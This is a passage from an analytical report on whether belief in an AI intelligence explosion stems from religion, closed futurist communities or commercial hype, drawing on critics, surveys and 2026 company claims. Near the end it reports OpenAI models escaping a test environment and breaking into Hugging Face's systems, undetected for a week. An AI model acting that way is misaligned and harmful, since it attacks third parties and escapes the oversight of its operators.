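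Lanier (2014) worries more about the damage the belief does. In *The Myth Of AI*, he argues that talk of AI "adds a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field, and that people who welcome superior machines and people who dread them share one mythology. He blames extravagant promises for the "AI winters", when disappointed investors withdraw. He also points out that translation programs depend on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who aren't paid for them. He says companies hide this work if they present the program as an independent being, much as priests once claimed people's labour on behalf of a god. Becker similarly complains that inventors who believe technology follows a fixed course can deny responsibility for where it leads. Both complaints could be justified even if an intelligence explosion were coming.

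Lanier attributes the belief to fear. In a 2010 article quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010), he says that computer scientists are as terrified by the human condition as anyone else and want an answer to death. Geraci takes a more elaborate account from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. On this account, people trade with each other for what they lack, but nobody can sell them immortality, so they invented gods to trade with. Those who stop believing in the gods still want to live forever, and they look to science for it. Geraci says that this theory of religion's origin "may be wildly inaccurate" and that nobody can prove it, but he thinks it perfectly explains why some people now expect salvation from scientists.

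The theory that hopes of uploading come from Christian stories about the end of the world fits well in hindsight, so it needs a test that it could fail. If the theory is right, these hopes should be rarer among people who grew up with other stories, and Japan may offer a test. Shinto, the indigenous Japanese religion, finds sacred power in many kinds of objects, including manufactured ones, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci finds that Japanese culture has made a different place for robots, but he says the subject needs considerably more data. Even a clear difference would be evidence only about the desire for salvation and would not show how well machines can design machines.

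### The debunking argument

*Waiting for the Rapture* comes close to using the comparison as a refutation. The editorial asks why a mere journalist should doubt that some people alive today will live indefinitely, and answers that "we all know it's wrong". It mentions weak extrapolations and a poor grasp of neuroscience, but gives more weight to a suspected motive, objecting "most of all" that Kurzweil's followers expect these advances soon enough to save their own lives.

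Applied to the intelligence explosion, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Advocates believe in the explosion because they long to escape death, or because they absorbed apocalyptic stories from their culture.
2. These causes would have led them to believe in it whether or not it was true.
3. The fact that they believe in it is therefore no evidence for it.
4. The explosion will therefore not happen.

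The first premise is plausible for Kurzweil, who has named his father's death as the original reason for his interest, but much less plausible as a general rule. Hofstadter came to think an explosion very possible while hating the idea, and people who expect the machines to kill them get little comfort from that belief. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the claim that forecasters choose dates just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it. A critic could reply that predicting doom offers other rewards, such as a sense of importance, and this may be true of some people. But if hope explains the optimists and self-importance explains the pessimists, the theory can explain any forecast and no longer predicts who will believe what.

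The second premise also fits some beliefs better than others. Someone who longs for eternal life could easily come to believe that uploading will work by 2045, but that longing doesn't explain why anyone should think a machine better than people at designing machines could improve its own design. Good gave a reason for thinking so, and critics can examine it without knowing anything about his hopes.

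Even if both premises are true, the third step follows but the fourth doesn't. A man who bets on a horse because it has his daughter's name has no evidence that it will win, but it may still win. The third step is useful against an appeal to authority, and John Horgan uses it that way in *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American. *The New York Times* had implied that readers should take the Singularity seriously because accomplished people believe in it. Horgan answered that he also knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

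Most of these critics rest their case on arguments other than the comparison with religion. Horgan also argues that neuroscience and genetics keep uncovering new layers of complexity, and that ten years of work on the human genome had produced few treatments. Szabo argued from the limits of physics and from the advantage that specialised machines have over general ones. Becker, after a long technical argument, concludes that Kurzweil is neither crazy nor stupid but "just mistaken." Kurzweil's thoughts about death have no bearing on whether these arguments are sound.

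Horgan's change of view shows how little readers can learn about the danger or the evidence from the label "cult". In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls that in 2008 he treated the Singularity as a joke and a harmless cult for techies. He still calls it a cult, but it now scares him, partly because ChatGPT surprised him and partly because the billionaires who believe in some version of it have political power.

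### How far belief should fall

Religious features might still be weak evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose a reader gives an intelligence explosion a 20 per cent chance of being real. She thinks a false claim of this kind would have an 80 per cent chance of acquiring religious features, because people who invent stories about superhuman machines tend to borrow from older stories. She puts the chance at 60 per cent for a true claim, because a machine that really surpassed humanity would also remind people of gods.

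On her figures, 200 of 1,000 claims like this one would be true, and 120 of those would have religious features. Of the 800 false claims, 640 would have them. That makes 760 claims that look religious, of which 120, or about 16 per cent, are true. Noticing the resemblance should therefore lower her estimate from 20 per cent to about 16.

The drop is small because the features are common among both true and false claims. Her estimate would fall to 5 per cent if only about 17 per cent of true claims looked religious and 80 per cent of false ones still did. To justify a drop that large, a critic would have to show that real transformations of this size seldom attract religious language.

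The critic could also count the features separately. If each of the five in the table had a 60 per cent chance of accompanying a true claim and an 80 per cent chance of accompanying a false one, independently of the others, her estimate would fall to about 6 per cent. But the features aren't independent. Someone who believes in a machine with nearly unlimited power will naturally wonder whether it could cure ageing or might kill everyone. As Geraci himself points out, Western culture also supplies the features as a set, so they should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

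A reader's belief in an intelligence explosion can fall much further if it rested on other people's authority. Suppose she at first gave the explosion a 5 per cent chance, and went up to 20 only because many capable engineers took it seriously. If she learned that all of them would have believed in it anyway, out of a longing for immortality, their opinion would not be evidence for it and she should return to 5 per cent. If she had reached 20 per cent by studying Good's argument herself, the discovery would give her no reason to go back.

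### Replies and the best rejoinder

Kurzweil had told *Fortune* that his outlook was about mathematics. In *The Singularity Is Near* he also says that he came to it by trying to time his inventions, not by looking for a substitute for faith. This fits poorly with what he says about his father, although grief could have drawn him to a subject that he then studied for practical reasons. In a 2017 essay reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, Meghan O'Gieblyn reports a broader defence: many transhumanists see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment who rely on reason and evidence, and most are atheists. Atheism is a weak defence against Geraci, who argues that people who reject God can keep the promises that went with him. The appeal to evidence is a better defence, but critics then have to examine that evidence.

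Vinge anticipated the comparison in an afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, calling it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 would coincide with objective evidence of a coming singularity. This is the right kind of answer, since an idea can be fashionable for bad reasons and still be supported by good ones, though he assumed that his evidence was sound. Yudkowsky argued more generally, in his 2007 essay "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", that critics should answer an idea's strongest advocates, because foolish people can believe something true.

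Defenders can make a stronger reply by citing nuclear war, a secular danger that people have described in apocalyptic language for eighty years. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, later said that its test had reminded him of a god's words in the *Bhagavad Gita*. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published a Doomsday Clock since 1947, and preachers have found nuclear war in the Book of Revelation. Geraci writes in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* that conflict with the Soviet Union produced anxieties in popular culture, science and religion. The warheads were real throughout, and anyone who had inferred from the language that the danger was imaginary would have been seriously mistaken.

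The critics' best reply is that the evidence for the bomb came before most of this language. By the time people spoke of doomsday clocks, the bomb had destroyed two cities and physicists could explain how. Nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion. Hopes and inherited stories influence belief more when direct evidence is scarce, so it is reasonable to be more suspicious of them here.

This is a fair reason to demand evidence, but the history of the bomb also includes a case that supports the other side. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, in which they destroy the great cities and lead to a peaceful world government. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year, several years before anyone could demonstrate one. A sceptic in 1933 could have correctly traced his idea to an apocalyptic novel and still been wrong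 to dismiss it as fantasy. However, the example is subject to a selection effect, since we remember Szilard because he was right. A fair count would include the forgotten people whose ideas came from novels and led nowhere.

A count of past apocalyptic predictions would probably favour the critics. Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have a poor record of bringing about apocalypses, and predictions of the end of the world have failed many times. That record is a good reason to start by giving a new prediction a low probability. It is slightly weaker evidence against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one, but many predictions of paradise have failed too. Most of the predictions also came from scripture and revelation, so their failure is little evidence about an argument based on how machines are designed. Geraci adds that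 advocates don't fully address the size of the leap from programs that answer email to godlike machines. That is an ordinary objection about missing steps, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with religion.

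## How futurist communities form and keep their beliefs

Many of the people who expect an intelligence explosion met on the same mailing lists, spoke at the same conferences and took money from the same donors, and some shared houses. Critics argue that such a community could become certain of the idea whether or not it was true, even if its members weren't hoping for paradise.

### Inside and outside arguments

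Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave this criticism its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his site Idle Words. He asks his audience to imagine that people in robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. A listener who takes the *inside view* examines their reasons and might find no flaw in them after an hour. Someone taking the *outside view* notices the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that they are a cult, however good their arguments sound.

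Cegłowski uses both inside and outside arguments against the intelligence explosion. One of his inside arguments is that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. A runaway machine would need a part of itself that it could keep improving in this way. In his outside arguments, he points to the grandiosity of people who think they are saving trillions of future lives, and to the credit enthusiasts give each other for outlandish ideas.

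Some of these outside arguments give more reason to doubt the belief than others. Grandiosity is an effect of the belief, and a true belief can make people grandiose too. But if a group rewards outlandishness, its opinions become less reliable, which is a reason to discount them. Cegłowski also includes the argument that nobody can test the theory with present technology, but that is an objection to the claim itself.

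The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, replied point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The reply accepts that looking like a crank is evidence against someone, but argues that it should count for little once a listener has heard the arguments. It adds that outside arguments work just as well against unusual ideas that are true. For example, if the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, almost everything in history would have been evidence against him.

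Which of them is right depends on how well the listener can tell good arguments from bad. Suppose she gives a strange claim a 5 per cent chance of being true, and that true claims like it would persuade her 90 per cent of the time. Being persuaded should raise her estimate to 32 per cent if false claims persuade her only 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 7 per cent if they persuade her 60 per cent of the time. Cegłowski counts himself among the people whom false claims often persuade, since late-night radio programmes used to convince him that a UFO was about to abduct him.

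### How a filter produces agreement

Max More and Tom Bell founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 for fellow transhumanists. In the 1990s, the Extropians' mailing list brought together Hanson, Yudkowsky, Szabo and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People subscribed because they already liked the ideas. Yudkowsky's institute ran the Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012, and in 2009 he started the forum LessWrong. Each new venue drew much of its audience from people who had enjoyed an earlier one. This didn't guarantee agreement, since Szabo became a critic.

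Suppose that 1,000 able people assess a bad argument and 10 per cent of them wrongly accept it. Those 100 start a forum, while the other 900 go back to their own work. The forum's members are all able people who reached the same conclusion independently, but their agreement doesn't show that the argument is good. A good argument that 60 per cent accepted would have produced a forum of 600 people who agreed just as completely. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider needs to know what share of the original 1,000 accepted the argument, and they can't learn that from the forum.

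The economist Philip Trammell describes a subtler version in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. People meet a long argument one step at a time, and those who find a step unconvincing leave. If 1,000 people start a ten-step argument and each step convinces 80 per cent of those who reach it, about 107 will accept the whole argument. Someone who left at the fourth step will hear from all 107 that this step is fine, and most of the outsiders who considered it will agree. Each sceptic's objection then seems eccentric, although nearly nine in ten people rejected the argument at some step.

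A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* points out that people who promote any idea, good or bad, hear so many poor objections that over time they learn to ignore critics, and so may miss good objections.

But every field selects its members. Few people who think number theory is worthless become number theorists, yet the theorems number theorists prove are still true. Selection means the community's agreement isn't evidence for its argument, but it doesn't make the argument any better or worse. An outsider can also look up the objections of the 900 who left, though often they wrote them down only briefly or not at all. MIRI paid people for years to develop its case, whereas Cegłowski made his in a 45-minute talk.

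Recent testimony from inside the AI companies was selected in a similar way. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some current or former employees talk this way, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

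Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Some company researchers suggested a selection effect, in which "deep believers" leave universities for the companies. One former company researcher said instead that people inside had watched progress firsthand and seen one predicted obstacle after another fail to appear. That would be a respectable reason for believing, and it would produce the same gap. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to ask researchers their views before they moved to a company and again a few years later.

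### Deference, money and shared houses

Selection explains who joins, but critics also say that the community discourages members from changing their minds. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in a 2021 LessWrong post that someone in the community reproached her for doubting that human-level AI would come soon. The person said she must believe she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She also wrote that people had discouraged her from publishing her estimate of when AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion might make it arrive sooner.

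If people must outrank a founder before they may disagree with him, the agreement of a hundred members adds no independent support for his view. The worry about publishing may have been sincere, and would be reasonable if the danger were as great as they thought, but not publishing removed a chance to find mistakes. Taylor's account is one person's memory, and others who had been there disputed parts of it. She also published it on the community's own forum, where it drew hundreds of comments, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on dissent.

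Appeals to expert opinion seem to do little to persuade people outside the group. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a trial of several arguments that AI is dangerous. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk, although advocates use it constantly in public.

Money and friendship connected the same people. The investor Peter Thiel helped fund the Singularity Institute and its Summits. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 Summit and used the occasion to meet him, and he became one of their first investors. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. On its page about the grant, the foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and lived in the same house as its director, Holden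 Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, and nothing on the page shows that the friendships changed anyone's judgement. But a person in such a network who stops believing in the danger may have to disappoint an employer, a funder and a housemate at once. Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the rationalist community around LessWrong, asked in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025 why the community had produced so many small groups that went badly wrong. Brennan partly blamed isolation, because members who lived and worked together had few friends elsewhere to tell them that something was wrong. Most rationalists have never belonged to such a group, and Open Philanthropy has also funded *Asterisk*, so in this case shared funding paid for criticism of the community.

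Karnofsky's own history is hard to reconcile with the claim that the community enforces its beliefs. In 2012, when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, he posted a long attack on the Singularity Institute to LessWrong and advised people not to give it money. Readers rated the post among the highest on the site. Four years later Open Philanthropy began to fund the institute, by then called MIRI, despite continuing doubts about its research. These events fit both a critic's view that the network absorbed him and a defender's view that he thought about it for longer and partly changed his mind.

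### The TESCREAL account

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to these communities, think that a common ideology matters more than friendships. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, "The TESCREAL Bundle", groups seven movements under one acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread minds through space, effective altruists try to do the most good with a given sum of money, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

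Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideals, and that they descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think the ambition to perfect humanity now drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. They object to building it partly on engineering grounds, because nobody can test a system for safety without a definition of what it is for.

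The movements in the bundle are linked by people such as Bostrom, who wrote for the Extropians' list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later did much to inspire longtermism. But the bundle also includes people with opposite goals. Yudkowsky's institute campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while several company leaders with similar intellectual backgrounds are trying to build it. A shared ideology therefore can't do much to explain either effort. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have no opinion about self-improving machines. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh responded to earlier versions of the account by comparing it to a conspiracy theory and pointing out that transhumanism also has a tradition on the left.

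The argument from descent has its own weakness. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, but that doesn't make correlation coefficients less valid. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that they are criticising an aim and the harm it does to people, rather than disputing a technical claim. If so, their account bears on whether anyone *should* try to build such machines, not on whether runaway improvement is possible.

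### What AI researchers think of the argument

A survey of the wider field should show whether only a closed circle accepts the explosion argument. AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". In the survey's version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

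*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from the first wave, taken in 2016:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of them therefore gave it 40 per cent or less, and convinced opponents outnumbered convinced supporters by two to one. That is far from general ridicule, though it isn't an endorsement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though the table shows that the 2016 median only just falls in that band. The 50 per cent figure that 80,000 Hours quotes comes from these answers.

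The wording matters because a researcher can accept the argument and still think that the machines it requires are a century away, or expect a burst of progress that soon levels off. Researchers gave lower figures when AI Impacts asked about the two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chance was 20 per cent for a dramatic acceleration in technology and 10 per cent for AI vastly better than humans. For the thirty years after that point, the 2023 medians were 80 and 60 per cent. So the typical respondent thinks a large change is likely, but not within the first two years.

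Surveys are also subject to selection effects. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticizes an earlier poll, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), in which only 31 per cent of the people approached replied and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. AI Impacts avoids drawing respondents from its own conferences by writing to everyone who published at certain venues. However, it began as a project at MIRI, and in 2023 only 15 per cent of the people it contacted took part.

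If half of those who replied thought the argument had at least an even chance of being right, but only 30 per cent of the majority who did not reply would have agreed, the true share would be 33 per cent. The survey would then have seriously overestimated support, but a view held by a third of a scientific field would still not be confined to a sect.

Surveys of AI researchers may also miss believers. AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with 1,580 usable responses to 19,874 invitations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws. Respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more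 cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than the estimate from the year before.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller, more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. About 26 per cent thought that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, and 3 per cent thought that it never would. The figures are rough because the sample was small, and they do not show whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion.

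Prominent scientists have also co-written work on the subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists as co-authors Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Other co-authors work for OpenAI and Anthropic. Co-authors are also a selected group, and distinguished people can make the same mistake, but Hinton, Bengio and Barto made their reputations in universities long before LessWrong existed.

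### The quarrel between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Disagreement inside the movement is further evidence that it is not a sect. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing about an intelligence explosion on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. Hanson argued from economic history that farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, but had spread too widely for one village or firm to take over the world. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's reliance on abstract ideas about self-improving minds, because those ideas were untested on other problems. Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to rewrite itself would break the pattern, because every earlier burst of growth had left the human brain unchanged.

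Both men had written about a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. It implies that honest, perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion. The two men kept disagreeing anyway, and argued again in person in 2011. In 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange as a book, including Hanson's case against MIRI's founder.

Sects rarely do that, but both men already agreed that very fast change was coming. Someone who thought the subject was nonsense wouldn't have spent weeks debating it on a blog. The filter had already removed such people, so even a lively debate among those who remain covers a narrower range of opinion than exists outside the community.

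The community has at least made some of its disagreements testable. In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Christiano, who expected smoother progress, and they recorded their odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky said at least 16. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This single result favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because neither man had thought it likely.

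### Pressure on believers in universities

The social pressure against dissent that critics find among futurists also acts on sceptics. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that academics felt they couldn't discuss intelligence-explosion scenarios, or they would "lose funding or something". Another said that academics who raise the idea risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of the culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. These are a few remarks from a small study. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or personal contacts.

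Journalists can also be suspected of belonging to the community they cover. Tom Chivers wrote a sympathetic book about the rationalists, *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Aaronson (2019), in *Book Review*, expected the main complaint to be that Chivers understood the rationalists too well and so must secretly be one of them. If critics assume that anyone who understands the argument has joined the community, they will hear about it mostly from people who don't understand it.

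The selection example applies equally to sceptics. Suppose 1,000 people assess a good argument and 400 wrongly reject it. If the 600 who accept it keep quiet or leave for an AI company, a university department made up of the other 400 will agree that the idea is silly, and that agreement will prove nothing either. Sceptics do have one advantage, which is that they are more scattered. They seldom share a founder, a donor and a house, so fewer of their mistakes should come from personal loyalty, although a common academic culture can still lead them to make the same mistakes.

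Believers tend to think that sceptics haven't studied the arguments, and sceptics tend to think that believers have heard only one side. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to address both problems by having 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not read and argue with each other for eight weeks. Both groups' views changed little. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The groups were small, and the question was about catastrophe, which requires more than an intelligence explosion.

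## Hype and commercial motives

I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge had no AI products to sell when they wrote about an intelligence explosion. Many of the best-known people who predict one today run companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars, and critics say they make the prediction to attract that money.

### How an announcement pays

If a company announces that superintelligence is near, investors may pay more for its shares, good researchers may choose it over a rival, and politicians will take its calls. These benefits arrive as soon as people believe the announcement, perhaps years before anyone can check it. The company therefore has a reason to make the announcement whether or not it is true, so the announcement alone is weak evidence.

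Claims about self-improving machines can raise an AI company's value even if investors think they are unlikely to come true. Suppose an investor thinks a company is worth $500 billion as an ordinary software business, but would be worth $50 trillion if it were the first to build such machines. If she gives the second outcome a 2 per cent chance, she should value the company at about $1.5 trillion. If a confident interview raises her estimate to 3 per cent, that value rises by almost $500 billion.

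Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and that the first day's trading valued the company at around $2 trillion. Its revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) adds that the company had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. With commitments this large, Anthropic needs its investors to expect extraordinary growth.

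Warning that a product might kill people can work as advertising when the danger comes from the same skill that makes the product valuable. An AI system that can break into almost any network is also valuable to people who defend networks, so a warning about it is also a claim about its quality. Cigarette makers never advertised this way, but the harm from a cigarette is a side effect that no smoker wants. A warning can also make an AI company look responsible, and it may lead to regulations that a large company can afford to follow but a small rival can't.

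Warnings of danger work as marketing only if buyers expect someone to keep the danger under control, and they also have drawbacks. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A company's own warnings are obvious evidence for that charge. The commercial motive explains at most why executives repeat the idea of an intelligence explosion now, not where it came from.

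### The claims of 2026

Elon Musk declared in January that the singularity had arrived, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he posted the same claim in the summer. SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, sold shares to the public in June. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". He thought AI might have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*.

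On the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than Hassabis. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." He expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* notes that OpenAI had indicated it was preparing its own share offering.

Altman was using "singularity" in a gradual sense. He said that AI had been advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. In June 2025 he had already written, in a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, points out that this is not the sudden, uncontrolled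 break of science fiction. It is also much closer to Kurzweil's curve than to Good's loop.

The looser meaning of "singularity" makes the claim much easier to defend, but the word keeps the excitement of the older meaning. A listener hears that runaway machine progress has begun, and a speaker who is challenged can say he only meant that things are changing fast. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted in The Week, accepted that a gentler singularity might be under way but saw "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle". On that reading, Altman is right about the pace of change but has said nothing about an intelligence explosion. Hassabis was more careful, since his image of the foothills implies that the singularity has not yet arrived.

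Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. This is a forecast of recursive self-improvement, not of an explosion, but people can check it because it has a date and a fairly clear condition.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the description of its business and risks that a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes the founders' opening letter, which says, "To build AI is to harness cognition itself." The founders believe that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, according to *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026).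 Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic also cites an outside estimate that AI will have an economic impact of up to $22.5 trillion by 2031, and suggests that this figure is probably too low.

Warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says its models might develop faster than it can evaluate them, now that they contribute to its research. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company adds that self-improving models could pass hidden flaws on to their successors.

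In June, the Miami Herald proposed judging Anthropic's sincerity by whether its language about slowing down stayed in the prospectus's risk factors after lawyers and bankers reviewed it. This is a poor test because investors can sue over a danger that a prospectus left out, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, even those the executives privately doubt.

The tone of the prospectus is better evidence. If warnings of doom sold shares, Anthropic would have emphasized them there. Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal business. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) instead found the company's effort to warn investors remarkable. Both reactions make sense, since the warnings are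 extreme for a prospectus but mild by the standards of people who have spent years writing about human extinction.

Anthropic was much more open about self-improvement. thezvi reads "closing the loop" as the core of its business plan, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The commercial motive is therefore a stronger reason to doubt Anthropic's claims that it is close to closing the loop than to doubt its warnings, which weakens the case of critics who focus on the warnings.

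In a later, more specific version of the filing, Anthropic says that it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", but that it has not found any current model to be past it. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the company doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight. Saying the threshold may be near is good for the share price, but Anthropic is also saying plainly that the explosion has not started.

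### The sceptics' answers

Gary Marcus answered that nobody should take these executives seriously, because "none of them has actually defined what they mean". The complaint is fair to Musk and Altman but not to Clark. Marcus also commented on Altman's character. He said that Altman was "simply aping Elon", and he had earlier compared Altman's promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos.

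Marcus pointed to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again as evidence that the singularity hasn't come. This shows that AI is less useful in some jobs than its buyers hoped. It has little bearing on AI research, because a company could automate its own laboratory years before anyone automated customer service.

Marcus also said that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". That is true of any system whose operators know what it is doing. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It could then contain them, so Marcus is right that people can shut such systems off, but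 for a week nobody knew that they needed to.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious machines as speculative and "made up". He treated the two as one question, although a machine could improve its successors without being conscious, and The Week reports no technical argument from him. His commercial interests could explain either this opinion or the opposite one. Nvidia benefits from hype because it sells chips to AI companies and was among the partners investing in Anthropic alongside the public offering, but it also benefits from calm because frightened governments might restrict the chips.

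The most substantial reply came from Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney. They argue that asking whether AI is more intelligent than people makes no sense, because "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do", but it talks like a person, so listeners imagine a mind catching up with theirs.

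Their description of uneven ability is still accurate, as the blunder about the upright nail in Hofstadter's paper illustrates. But "hopeless" is a risky word, because developers keep fixing the best examples. As with the Turing test, a weakness counts against Good's argument only if it affects something needed to design AI systems.

Riemer and Peter also read the Hugging Face attack as a "gross failure of security governance" by OpenAI rather than a sign of emerging superintelligence. OpenAI had reduced the models' safety refusals for the test, which supports this reading. But the models also exploited a previously unknown software flaw, according to IBTimes UK. Bad supervision explains why the models got the chance to attack, but they also needed considerable skill to take it.

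Nick Bostrom saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems can't keep learning from experience. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Developers partly compensate for this by letting models keep written notes, but notes are a poor substitute for what a researcher learns over ten years in a laboratory.

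### Conduct that costs money

Companies can easily say they are worried, so a better way to judge their sincerity is to look at what they give up. An action is evidence of sincerity if it required a sacrifice that a company that only wanted to *look* worried would not have made.

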